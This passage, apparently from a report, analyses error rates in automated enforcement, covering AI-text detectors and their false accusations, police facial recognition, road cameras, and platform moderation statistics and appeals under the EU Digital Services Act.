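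The copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts on 127 items, and these were the items on which human raters disagreed most. This pattern identified contested items about equally well with three different language models. It did so better than a simple measure of how much the copies' reasons differed, but it was no better when the researchers gave all five copies the same instructions. A single model with one set of instructions may therefore give little sign that other readings exist.

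Consistent enforcement can make disagreement about a rule harder to see. Suppose 100 posts quote the same violent song lyric, and 60% of moderators think this breaks the rule. If each post goes to a different moderator, the moderators will remove about 60. A perfectly consistent model removes all 100 or none. It treats users alike, which is an improvement, and a single correction can reverse every decision. But the moderators still disagree as much as before, and the operator no longer has a mixed record of decisions that would reveal this.

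Each of the 52 speeding programs would issue the same tickets every time it processed the drive, so an operator who tested only one would find no inconsistency. The experimenters saw the disagreement only because they had commissioned many programs. An operator can similarly give the same rule and the same posts to models from different developers, with several reasonable versions of the instructions, and compare the verdicts. Agreement would be weak evidence that the models had read the rule correctly, since models often share mistakes, but disagreement would point to the clauses that someone with authority over the rule still needs to settle.

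A strong model might also change people's minds. Moderators who disagree about a post could read a model's explanation of the rule and then judge the post again. If they moved closer to agreement whether the explanation favoured removing the post or leaving it up, the model would be persuading them without showing that either reading is better. If only one of the explanations brought them closer, that would be some evidence that they had disagreed because of a misunderstanding.

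## Tests of detectors for AI-written text

Many schools and publishers forbid undisclosed AI writing, and some enforce the ban with detectors, programs that score how closely a text resembles a language model's output. Honest and dishonest writers can produce similar prose, and people disagree about which uses of AI the ban covers. The share of offenders varies greatly between settings, and a falsely accused student can lose a degree.

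*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Twice as many Black teenagers as white and Latino teenagers said this. These accusations are self-reported, and some accusers may have relied on a hunch instead of a detector.

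### Two theorems that seem to conflict

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, set a ceiling on how well any detector can perform. They measure performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI-written text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing achieves 0.5 and perfect ranking achieves 1. If TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, then:

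AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

TV is the largest possible gap between a detector's hit rate and its false positive rate. On a graph of hit rate against false positive rate, every detector's curve therefore stays on or below a line that starts at height TV and rises until it reaches 1. The area under that line is the ceiling on AUROC. The best detector usually falls slightly short of this ceiling because its curve may touch the line at only one threshold. In the numerical example with normal curves, the ceiling is 0.991 and the best AUROC is 0.983.

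When a detector is used to accuse people, its detection rate at a low false-positive rate matters more than the area under its ROC curve. If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI-written text is 0.5, the area can be as high as 0.875, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 51% of AI-written ones. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV may shrink as models get better at imitating people.

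Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the ceiling but point out that TV grows with the amount of text. Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of AI-written sentences and 45% of human ones, and sentences are independent. The TV distance for a single sentence is only 0.1. The table shows the lowest achievable error when both kinds of text are equally common.

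| Sentences examined | Lowest error | TV |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.10 |
| 30 | 29% | 0.42 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.999 |

Both results hold because the ceiling on a detector's performance rises with the amount of text it receives. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent samples accumulate, provided that the two distributions differ at all. Halving the distance per sample roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. Their motivating example is a social media account with many posts, which provides much more text than a teacher has in one essay of thirty sentences.

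A single author's writing is unlikely to meet the independence assumption. Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a version for dependent text, but, as with the correlated scores discussed earlier, a longer essay may only provide more evidence that an honest student writes like a language model. Schnell objects more generally that there is no single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild, a novelist and a scientist working in a second language write differently, and AI models also differ in the text they produce. A detector for general use has to separate every plausible human distribution from every plausible AI one, and more text helps only when the two distributions being compared differ.

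### The 2023 result on non-native writers

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence of false accusations. It tested seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of these essays as AI-written, compared with 5.1% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. The average fell to 11.6% after ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, so AI assistance made them look more human, as Schnell observes.

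The proposed explanation was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, and so does prose by people with a limited vocabulary. However, the two groups of writers also differed in age, topic and purpose, which weakens the comparison.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, repeated the comparison in Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three kinds of detector. Non-native essays were on average harder for a language model to predict than native ones. Learners' grammatical mistakes make a text less predictable, and in Czech, which has many word endings, this outweighed the effect of a small vocabulary. One simple detector, trained mostly on news and magazines, wrongly flagged 8.7% of non-native and 6.2% of native pupils' essays, a difference that chance could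 explain. The same detector flagged 80% of thesis abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, so genre affected its results far more than the writer's first language did.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared each of 135,389 academic documents with a version edited by a native speaker, so that author and topic stayed the same. Editing led some detectors to flag more documents and others to flag fewer. Among documents from before ChatGPT, the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25% to 32% after editing, while the share flagged by MAGE fell from 17% to 8%. An author who pays for editing therefore cannot know whether it will make the document more or less likely to be flagged.

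Across the 13 detectors, false positive rates on the unedited documents ranged from 0% to 100%. The highest rates are poor evidence of how much human and AI-written texts overlap. Four detectors flagged nearly everything, which makes their thresholds useless, but their scores might still rank texts sensibly. Park and colleagues used all 13 as released, as a busy teacher might, without adjusting them to academic prose.

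### Commercial detectors on writing from before ChatGPT

The two commercial detectors that researchers tested most in 2026, GPTZero and Pangram, wrongly flagged far less human writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested both on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. Applicants in the first three years, 2020 to 2022, submitted their essays before ChatGPT's release or within a day of it, so practically every flag on those essays was false. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly rates.

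| Verdicts that count as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrongly flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

From 2023, the programme prohibited any use of generative AI, so a "mixed" verdict (partly human, partly AI) also points to a violation. Enforcing the whole rule produces roughly ten or more times as many false accusations as pursuing only essays judged to be mainly AI-written.

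The applicant column is higher because each person submitted five essays. In the worst year, 2.8% of essays and 11.9% of applicants had a false Pangram flag, so at most about 2% of applicants had two or more false flags. Requiring two flagged essays would have cut false accusations by roughly four fifths, but it would also have missed anyone who used AI for only one essay.

These false positive rates matter more when fewer people use AI. In 2025, GPTZero labeled 29% of essays "AI" with high confidence. If its false positive rate was still at most 0.3%, no more than about 1% of those flags were false. But suppose only 1% of the essays in a class are AI-written and a detector catches 90% of them. With a false positive rate of 0.3%, about a quarter of its flags would be false. With a rate of 2.8%, about three quarters would be.

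Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested both detectors on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1%. The companies may have used published abstracts as examples of human writing when training their detectors, but they are much less likely to have used private admissions essays.

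Of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Karr and colleagues rightly do not call these false positives, since some authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts and 2% of the chemistry ones, and the researchers infer that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. But theology abstracts from the earlier period triggered no flags, so part of the gap may reflect greater use of AI rather than theologians' style.

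The abstracts also allow a rough estimate of TV. Pangram caught 97% of the abstracts that an AI model wrote from the full text of the older articles, with no false positives on the originals, so TV between those two kinds of text must be about 0.97 or more. When the model only rewrote an existing abstract, Pangram caught 64%. TV is therefore not yet as small as Sadasivan and colleagues feared when current models write whole passages. However, after another program rewrote the AI texts to sound human, each detector caught less than 4% of them.

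### Other languages, short texts and autistic writers

These low rates do not extend to every detector or language. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (Ozaman, 2026) tested five free detectors, all trained on English, on 1,530 Kazakh passages written before ChatGPT. One flagged 81.4% of the passages, and another flagged 79.6% of the student reports and essays. A third flagged no human-written passages, but it also flagged no machine-written ones, so a low false positive rate alone does not show that a detector works. If 5% of submissions were machine-written, 93% of one detector's flags and 97% of another's would be on work written by people.

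Adjusting the thresholds did not help. When Ozaman set them to flag about 1% of human text, no detector caught more than 1.3% of machine text. Many of the human passages were damaged or incomplete, but the worst detector also flagged 28 of the 33 passages that Ozaman judged sound in a random check. GPTZero and Pangram do not list Kazakh as a supported language, so these results apply to the free detectors a Kazakh school can download, not to the best detectors for English.

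Detectors trained on Kazakh did much better. Ozaman's own detector flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85% of text from the AI models it was trained on. It caught only 61% of text from two Kazakh-built models that were not in its training data, which suggests that detectors can miss more text from models newer than they are. One of the trained detectors wrongly flagged 7.6% of full passages but 24.4% of 50-word excerpts, partly because the machine-written examples in its training data were shorter than the human ones, so it had learned to treat short length as a sign of AI.

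Chambers and Kelley examined whether detectors flag autistic writers more often than other writers. They ran a detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums. It flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. With every post cut to 300 words, it flagged 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small. Low perplexity does not explain it, since perplexity was about equal in the two groups.

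The researchers inferred who was autistic from which forum people used, which probably makes the comparison less accurate. They tested only one detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its early model GPT-2. The result is a reason to test current detectors for the same bias, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform.

### One text, several definitions of AI writing

All of these error rates depend on what counts as AI writing, as two invented essays illustrate. In essay A, the argument is the student's own, but an AI model supplied 60% of the final words when the student asked it to polish the prose. In essay B, the student wrote 90% of the words, but the model supplied the thesis and the main argument.

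| Rule | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| No AI text at all | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI may not supply most of the words | Forbidden | Allowed |
| AI may only polish the language | Allowed | Forbidden |
| AI may not supply key ideas or arguments | Allowed | Forbidden |

*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) introduces AITDNA, a test collection that makes it possible to measure this effect. Ninety-nine people wrote texts in an editor that recorded every change, every request to an AI model and every reply. The researchers discarded texts containing long passages pasted from elsewhere. Of the 362 that remained, about three quarters were written jointly by a person and AI. On average, half the words came from AI, and each text switched between human and AI wording about 23 times. The recordings allowed the researchers to apply different definitions of AI-written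 text to the same texts and compare the detectors' verdicts with each.

Under a rule against texts at least half written by AI, GPTZero wrongly flagged 11.5% of the permitted texts and Pangram 15.5%. These figures are much higher than those for admissions essays, but they aren't directly comparable because the permitted texts included joint work with less than half AI wording, and a "mixed" verdict counted as a flag. Under a total ban on AI, many of the same flags would have been correct.

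The researchers also judged sentences one at a time under a rule that permits AI only for polishing. GPTZero wrongly flagged 54% of permitted sentences and Pangram 60%. When the rule instead forbade AI sentences that answered the assignment or contained a key idea, GPTZero wrongly flagged 50% and Pangram 56%. These errors probably occur because both detectors are good at recognising AI wording but have no access to the request that produced it.

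A language model applied these two rules to each sentence, and two researchers checked 70 of its labels. The researchers agreed well but not perfectly, even with the full history. A complete record therefore removes most of the overlap but leaves a few disputes, such as whether a reworded sentence contains a new idea.

University rules and prompts for AI editing are rarely so precise. Karr and colleagues describe their lightest rewriting as a stand-in for permitted assistance, and Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results. But they asked the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and make at least some changes. Many teachers would not regard that as correcting grammar, so whether those flags are errors depends on what the course allows.

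### Whether to use detectors at all

The best argument for using detectors is that without them, people often rely on their own suspicions. Isley and colleagues had five admissions officers guess which of 100 essays were AI-written. Measured against GPTZero's verdicts, their guesses had an AUROC of 0.70. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they thought were very likely AI-written. In the actual admissions rounds of 2023 and 2024, the office used no detector but admitted applicants with AI-written essays less often than similar applicants without them. An honest applicant whose prose arouses suspicion may therefore lose a place without being told of the suspicion. A detector that wrongly flags one essay in a thousand would be a considerable improvement, if officers trusted it enough to drop their own suspicions.

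*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues for regulated use. It recommends training and awareness instead of outright bans, and rules agreed on by the whole institution instead of decisions by individual teachers. Such rules would at least stop a teacher from reading an essay and then choosing the detector or threshold that confirms a suspicion.

Mixed authorship is the strongest reason for caution, because a detector may correctly flag AI-written text in work that broke no rule. Schnell separates four steps between a score and a sanction: the text resembles AI output, AI probably produced it, this student used AI, and this student broke the rule. Each step needs its own evidence, and a detector can help only with the first two.

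A detector that does not recognise a new model's writing mostly misses violations rather than flagging innocent people. A greater problem for the innocent is that the false positive rate on recent writing is hard to measure. Researchers know that essays written before AI writing tools existed are human, but students who now read AI prose every day may have begun to write like it. A university could measure the current rate by running its detector on essays that its students write under supervision.

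An accused student also has little evidence to respond to. A plagiarism checker shows the passage that the student supposedly copied, so anyone can compare the two, but Chambers and Kelley note that a detector cannot provide such evidence. Formal challenges are possible but can be burdensome. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a student at the University of Houston-Downtown won an appeal after receiving an F over supposedly AI-generated work. Another student is suing the University of Michigan over discipline for alleged AI use but cannot do so anonymously, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026).

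The two sides are easier to reconcile once the consequence for the student is specified. A good commercial detector seems accurate enough, in a language it supports, for choosing which essays to discuss with students. But a score alone is too weak a basis for failing or expelling someone, because it doesn't show what help the student received or whether the rule allowed it.

### Evidence beyond the finished text

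Some evidence of AI use comes from a text's content rather than its style. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis, pointing to fabricated references as evidence. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, and the student can respond by producing it. But even clear traces of AI do not settle whether someone committed fraud. In the Netherlands, a student whose thesis contained AI hallucinations (material made up by a model) was cleared of fraud, while two other students lost their cases, according to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026).

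Karr and colleagues recommend also reviewing the student's drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and explanation. An invented example shows how much each might add. Suppose 10% of essays in a course break the rule, and a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A flagged essay then has a 90% chance of being a violation, just short of the 91% that a cost ratio of ten requires. The last column gives this probability updated with the new evidence, assuming that the evidence is independent of the flag among honest students and among rule-breakers.

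| New evidence | Share of honest students | Share of rule-breakers | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the essay well in an oral examination | 80% | 40% | 82% |
| Explains it badly | 20% | 60% | 96% |
| Has a record of gradual drafting | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Has no such record | 10% | 90% | 99% |

With these figures, a student who does well in an oral examination avoids a sanction but is not cleared, because someone can study an essay that AI wrote. Schnell adds that performance also depends on time pressure and verbal fluency. A nervous student, or one working in a second language, may explain an honest essay badly. If a detector also wrongly flags these students, the assumption of independence fails and the 96% is too high.

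A drafting record is stronger evidence in this example, and it may also show what kind of help the student received. But it protects only students who knew to keep one. If only half of honest students did, a missing record would still raise the chance of a violation to 94%, enough for a sanction. Half of the honest students whom the detector flagged would then have no record and could be sanctioned. A university that intends to rely on drafts therefore has to tell students before they start writing.

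Software that records each keystroke and each request to an AI model also intrudes on every student in order to clear the few whom a detector wrongly flags. An oral examination intrudes only on flagged students, including about nine honest students in a course of 1,000 at a false positive rate of 1%.

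## Error records of automated enforcement in use

Some operators and auditors publish how many errors an enforcement system made and how many faces, photographs or posts it examined, so anyone can calculate an error rate. Press reports about wrongful bans and fines usually lack the total examined, but they often explain what went wrong.

### Police cameras that recognise faces

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with photographs on a police watchlist and alerts officers to likely matches. At the Cardiff football final mentioned earlier, 93% of the alerts were false. More recent British figures are much lower.

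| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per million faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, 2017 | about 170,000 | 2,297 | 13,500 |
| Metropolitan Police, about one year | over 3 million | 10 to 12 | 3 to 4 |
| Sussex Police | 180,000 | 0 | 0 |
| British Transport Police, 2026 trial | over 500,000 | 1 | 2 |

BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate as 0.0003%, or about ten false alerts. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, the commissioner put the number at 12. Either way, the rate is thousands of times lower than in Cardiff, so most of Cardiff's false alerts were avoidable. Better software, sharper watchlist photographs and a stricter threshold could all have contributed to the lower rate, but a stricter threshold also misses more wanted people.

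The railway trial had a similarly low rate of false alerts, but its cameras had scanned over 330,000 faces by June without a correct alert, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the total later passed 500,000, at a cost of £320,000, with no arrests directly from a match. In Sussex, the police counted 61 alerts, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. At the Sussex rate, the station cameras would have produced about 170 correct alerts.

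Perhaps the stations' watchlist was short, or few people on it took the train, or the cameras failed to recognise them. Nobody can tell which, because nobody counts the wanted people who walk past without triggering an alert. To measure the hit rate, the police would have to add volunteers to the watchlist and send them past the cameras.

The counts are also too small to support strong claims. Sussex Police calls its system "100 percent" accurate, but finding no false alerts in 180,000 faces is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17 false alerts per million faces. A "correct" alert means only that the person was on the list, which may be wrong or out of date.

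Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts were of black people. The force calls the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. An imbalance this large can be significant even in a small sample, and the force's claim holds only if roughly half or more of the faces it scanned were of black people. Assuming each false alert was independent, chance would produce eight or more out of ten about once in 18 times if half the faces were of black people, and less than once in 10,000 times if a fifth were. The watchlist could also affect the imbalance, since people are more likely to be confused with someone on it if it contains many faces like theirs.

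### Road cameras and the people who check their pictures

In Queensland, Australia, cameras photograph passing vehicles, and an AI system checks the images for drivers holding phones and people not wearing seat belts. Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes two rounds of human review before a fine is issued, first at the company that runs the cameras and then at the state's revenue office. The table combines the audit's figures for 2024 with figures that WhichCar, a motoring magazine, and iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* drew from the audit.

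| Stage | Number in 2024 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI assessments | 208.4 million | |
| Reviews at the camera company | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews at the revenue office | about 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines | about 114,000 | 83% |

About 96% of the AI's flags led to no fine, an even higher share than that of false alerts in Cardiff, but a driver whose photograph is rejected loses only some privacy. The system is also deliberately set to flag readily, which the auditors say lets people check more of the AI's assessments while its accuracy improves. Some of the rejected photographs may show real offences but be too blurred to prove them.

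The audit's figures give little indication of how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong, because the total includes fines that the state later withdrew. Individual cases show that both the AI and the reviewers can err. CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* describes how the revenue office fined a driver for having a phone on his lap. This error was avoidable, because the photographs showed the phone in a windscreen mount.

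Another mistake comes closer to being irreducible. Information Age's *AI seatbelt camera wrongly fined 1,842 drivers* mentions an Indian priest who was ticketed because his long beard hid his seat belt from an overhead camera. From that angle, a bearded man wearing a belt may look identical to one who isn't. A second camera could distinguish the two, and a rule against fining anyone when the picture doesn't show where the belt should be could prevent the wrongful fine.

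The cameras and reviewers correctly identified the offences of the 1,842 drivers in the title, but a design fault wrongly gave those drivers double demerit points, an error that a better classifier would not have prevented.

Victoria, another Australian state, at first sent offenders only advisory letters and began issuing fines in July 2023, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers*. Such a period allows an operator to find faults before anyone is fined because of them. The audit's video summary reports that the checking of images and issuing of fines work as intended, which gives some assurance about false accusations. It also reports that the responsible department does not know whether the cameras reduce accidents.

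### What Meta counts as a mistake

Meta began publishing the precision of its enforcement worldwide in 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and adds that Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. The two rates describe the same mistakes, first as a share of removals, of which about one in ten was wrong, and then as a share of everything posted. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports Meta's count of mistakes for that quarter as more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

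Meta estimates precision by having reviewers label a sample of the content it has acted on. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides. Correctness is therefore judged by Meta's own reading of its rules. If a rule is too broad, a removal that most users would consider unjust still counts as correct.

Some measured errors may be disagreements between reviewers. Suppose 60% of trained reviewers would call a certain post a violation, and one of them removes it. A majority of three other reviewers will call it innocent 35% of the time, even if nobody has been careless. Meta does not publish how often its labellers needed a third opinion, a figure that would help outsiders separate contested removals from plain mistakes.

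A single percentage also combines results for very different rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million threats with 60% precision, overall precision would still be 91%. Meta therefore estimates precision separately for each kind of violation before it adds up the mistakes, but readers can learn almost nothing about threats from the headline figure.

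The rise in precision on Instagram, from over 87% to about 92%, may have come from a better classifier, but a platform can also raise precision by removing only the clearest violations. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the platform misses. Meta estimates this through prevalence, the share of content views that involve violations. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, and Meta credits language models that caught more of it. Since overall precision did not fall, the drop in prevalence suggests a real improvement.

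Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced in March that Meta would use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. Changes in measurement can alter the results substantially. After Meta revised its training for reviewers in late 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to how reviewers labelled the samples, so a different understanding of the rule can raise the count of missed violations by half without any change in what people post.

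### Figures that platforms report to the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation (European Commission, *DSA brings transparency*). Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports in this format from eight platforms. The table gives the rates for the second half of 2025.

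| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Hit rate | Implied share of violations among tested cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | about 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | roughly 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | roughly 96% |
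| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | roughly 75% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | roughly 1% |

The last column follows from the other three. If all three rates describe the same sample, then the share of violations in it is

π = (1 − accuracy) / [hit rate × (1/precision + 1/hit rate − 2)]

For Snapchat this gives 145%. With a precision of 94% and a hit rate of 95%, accuracy cannot be lower than about 90%, so the reported accuracy of 84% must come from a different sample or a different way of averaging. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube also broke their figures down by country, although the template called for a breakdown by language.

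Violations are a tiny share of what people post, so a test sample that is 75% or 96% violations cannot consist of ordinary posts. TikTok's sample may consist largely of videos that its systems or users had already flagged. If so, the 93.8% hit rate measures how well the system sorts flagged videos and leaves out violations that were never flagged. Facebook's 52% looks far worse but may come from a harder test.

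YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% means little, because a program that flagged nothing would do about as well. Taken literally, the hit rate for users' videos means that YouTube's automated systems catch about one violation in 670. But YouTube reports a hit rate of 99.96% for advertisements, so it probably counts something different for users' videos.

Facebook's precision was 96% in its European report but a little over 90% in Meta's worldwide figures for the same half-year. The European figure covers automated systems, while the worldwide one includes mistakes by human reviewers, and languages and rules may also differ. TikTok (2025) reports 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025. For the second half, Social Media Today reports that TikTok confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions as correct. Reported removals rose from about 28 million to 112 million over the same period. The new template may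 explain both changes, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence that TikTok's systems got worse.

### What successful appeals reveal

*Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (European Commission, 2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed to them. An appeal gives a second opinion on an individual case, but only when someone chooses to challenge the decision, so this does not mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong.

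Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 90,000 of them by mistake. Users appeal 10% of the mistaken removals and 2% of the correct ones. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it grants 9,000 out of 27,200. The reversal rate is 33%, well above the true error rate of 9%, because users appeal mistaken removals more often. But those 9,000 reversals are only 0.9% of all removals. An operator that reports this share as its error rate understates the true rate tenfold, because it leaves out the 81,000 mistaken removals that nobody appealed.

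The second opinion can also be wrong. Moderators who see the same material as the first reviewer may repeat a mistake and so leave it hidden, and a new moderator may reverse the decision on a contested post because they read the rule differently. An independent body avoids some of these problems. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified under the Act, judges whether decisions were consistent with a platform's own policies. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the results for the year to March 2026.

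| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the platform after seeing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Disagreed after seeing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Decided for the user because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 | 72% |

Where the Centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Users won 88% of cases when default decisions are included, but those are penalties for not cooperating and don't show whether the platform was right. The 59% includes two kinds of error. The Centre reversed 52% of the removals it reviewed, and in 63% of the disputes about content that a platform had left up, it found that the platform should have acted.

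Complaints about suspended accounts are the largest group, but the Centre could learn least about them. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes, could review fewer than 150, and sided with the user in 35% of those it reviewed. The Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but in most cases the platform cannot or will not provide it, and sometimes it sends the user's profile text instead. Users given the heaviest sanction are therefore the least likely to get an independent verdict, and the 35% figure is a poor basis for estimating how many bans are wrong because so few cases were reviewed.

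The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, had existed for years before it considered how Meta disables accounts, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. In 2026 the Board criticised Meta's account bans.

### Why well-known cases went wrong

Discord, a chat platform, wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts between May 2026 and the discovery of the fault, and some 200 more in a single weekend. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such failures, cites reports that users had posted grids and other harmless pictures. Discord compares uploads with known harmful material and acknowledges, in an explanation that GMX quotes, that such matching can produce false positives. To allow for these errors, Discord had designed the system to pause a user's uploads until an employee had looked at the picture, but a bug made it ban the account instead.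 The same bug kept the ban in place after employees had cleared the user.

The false matches may have been hard to avoid, as with Apple's photo matching, but a software fault caused the bans. In the earlier sanctions example, a ban did an innocent person fifty times as much harm as a delay. By that measure, the fault made each false match fifty times as harmful, though it did not increase their number. In late 2025, a different kind of bug at Meta more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what the company calls a very brief period.

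In Michigan, the main fault was in the rule the state built into MiDAS, its software for finding fraud in unemployment insurance. The state used MiDAS to accuse more than 40,000 people, and a later audit found that 93% of the accusations it examined were wrong. The software treated discrepancies between records as signs of fraud, often with no employee involved. But fraud requires intent, and an honest mistake on a form can produce the same discrepancy as a lie.

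The false accusations were avoidable, even though the overlap between mistakes and lies may well have been irreducible given those records. If only 7% of people with such discrepancies are guilty, the rule with the fewest errors accuses none of them and is wrong in 7% of cases, whereas accusing them all is wrong in 93%. Accusing them all would be justified only if a missed fraud were more than 13 times as bad as a false accusation, which few people would accept when an accusation can cost someone their income. An employee could also have asked the claimants for an explanation, which would have added evidence that the records lacked.

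Britain's tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for families when incomplete travel records suggested that a parent had left the country for good. Some of these parents had returned by a route that the records did not cover. Their records looked the same as those of parents who had emigrated, so no analysis of the travel records alone could have told the two groups apart. But HMRC also collects tax on wages, and a parent still being paid by a British employer has probably not emigrated. A letter to the family before the suspension would have settled many of the remaining cases.

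None of these failures shows that a limit on classification forced the operator to punish innocent people. In Michigan and at HMRC, innocent and guilty cases overlapped in the data the system used, but the operator could have obtained more evidence or waited. Discord had arranged to do this, but its software did not carry it out.

### Flags that go to a person and flags that punish at once

In both the Cardiff football final and the audit of MiDAS, 93% of flags were false. In Cardiff, an officer could compare the face with the photograph and ask the person's name. A false alert might mean a few unpleasant minutes, or nothing if the officer saw the mistake first. In Michigan, the flag was an accusation of fraud, which the accused had to disprove. A system with poor precision can thus be tolerable if someone checks its flags, as long as checking is easy and can give the checker new information.

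A reviewer in Queensland can usually spot a phone in a picture as well as anyone, so even a second look at the same picture removes many errors. A police officer can do better by talking to the person and checking an identity card, which provide information the camera didn't capture.

Reviewers also need enough time, and their verdicts have to take effect. The camera company's staff check about 7,400 flagged images a day and forward one in twenty to the revenue office. Offences are much more common in these images, and the office approves five in six. Its staff may come to expect an offence in every picture, which could explain why they mistook a phone on a windscreen for one on someone's lap. At Discord, the reviewers did their work correctly, but their verdicts did not take effect and the users stayed banned.

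Large platforms far more often punish without waiting for human review. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. At the 97.6% precision TikTok reported for the previous half-year, about 2.3 million of these automated removals would have been mistakes. Checking every automated removal at 30 seconds per video would take about 816,000 hours, or roughly 900 people working full time for the half-year. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024, so this would be expensive but possible.

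Even if the reviewers never erred, they would have to watch about 42 videos, or about 21 minutes of work, for each mistake they prevented. That seems like little work to prevent a wrongful ban but a lot to restore a clip that a dozen people would have watched. The platform could hide a video while it waits for review, but this would delay videos that break no rules. It could also review only the removals that count towards a suspension.

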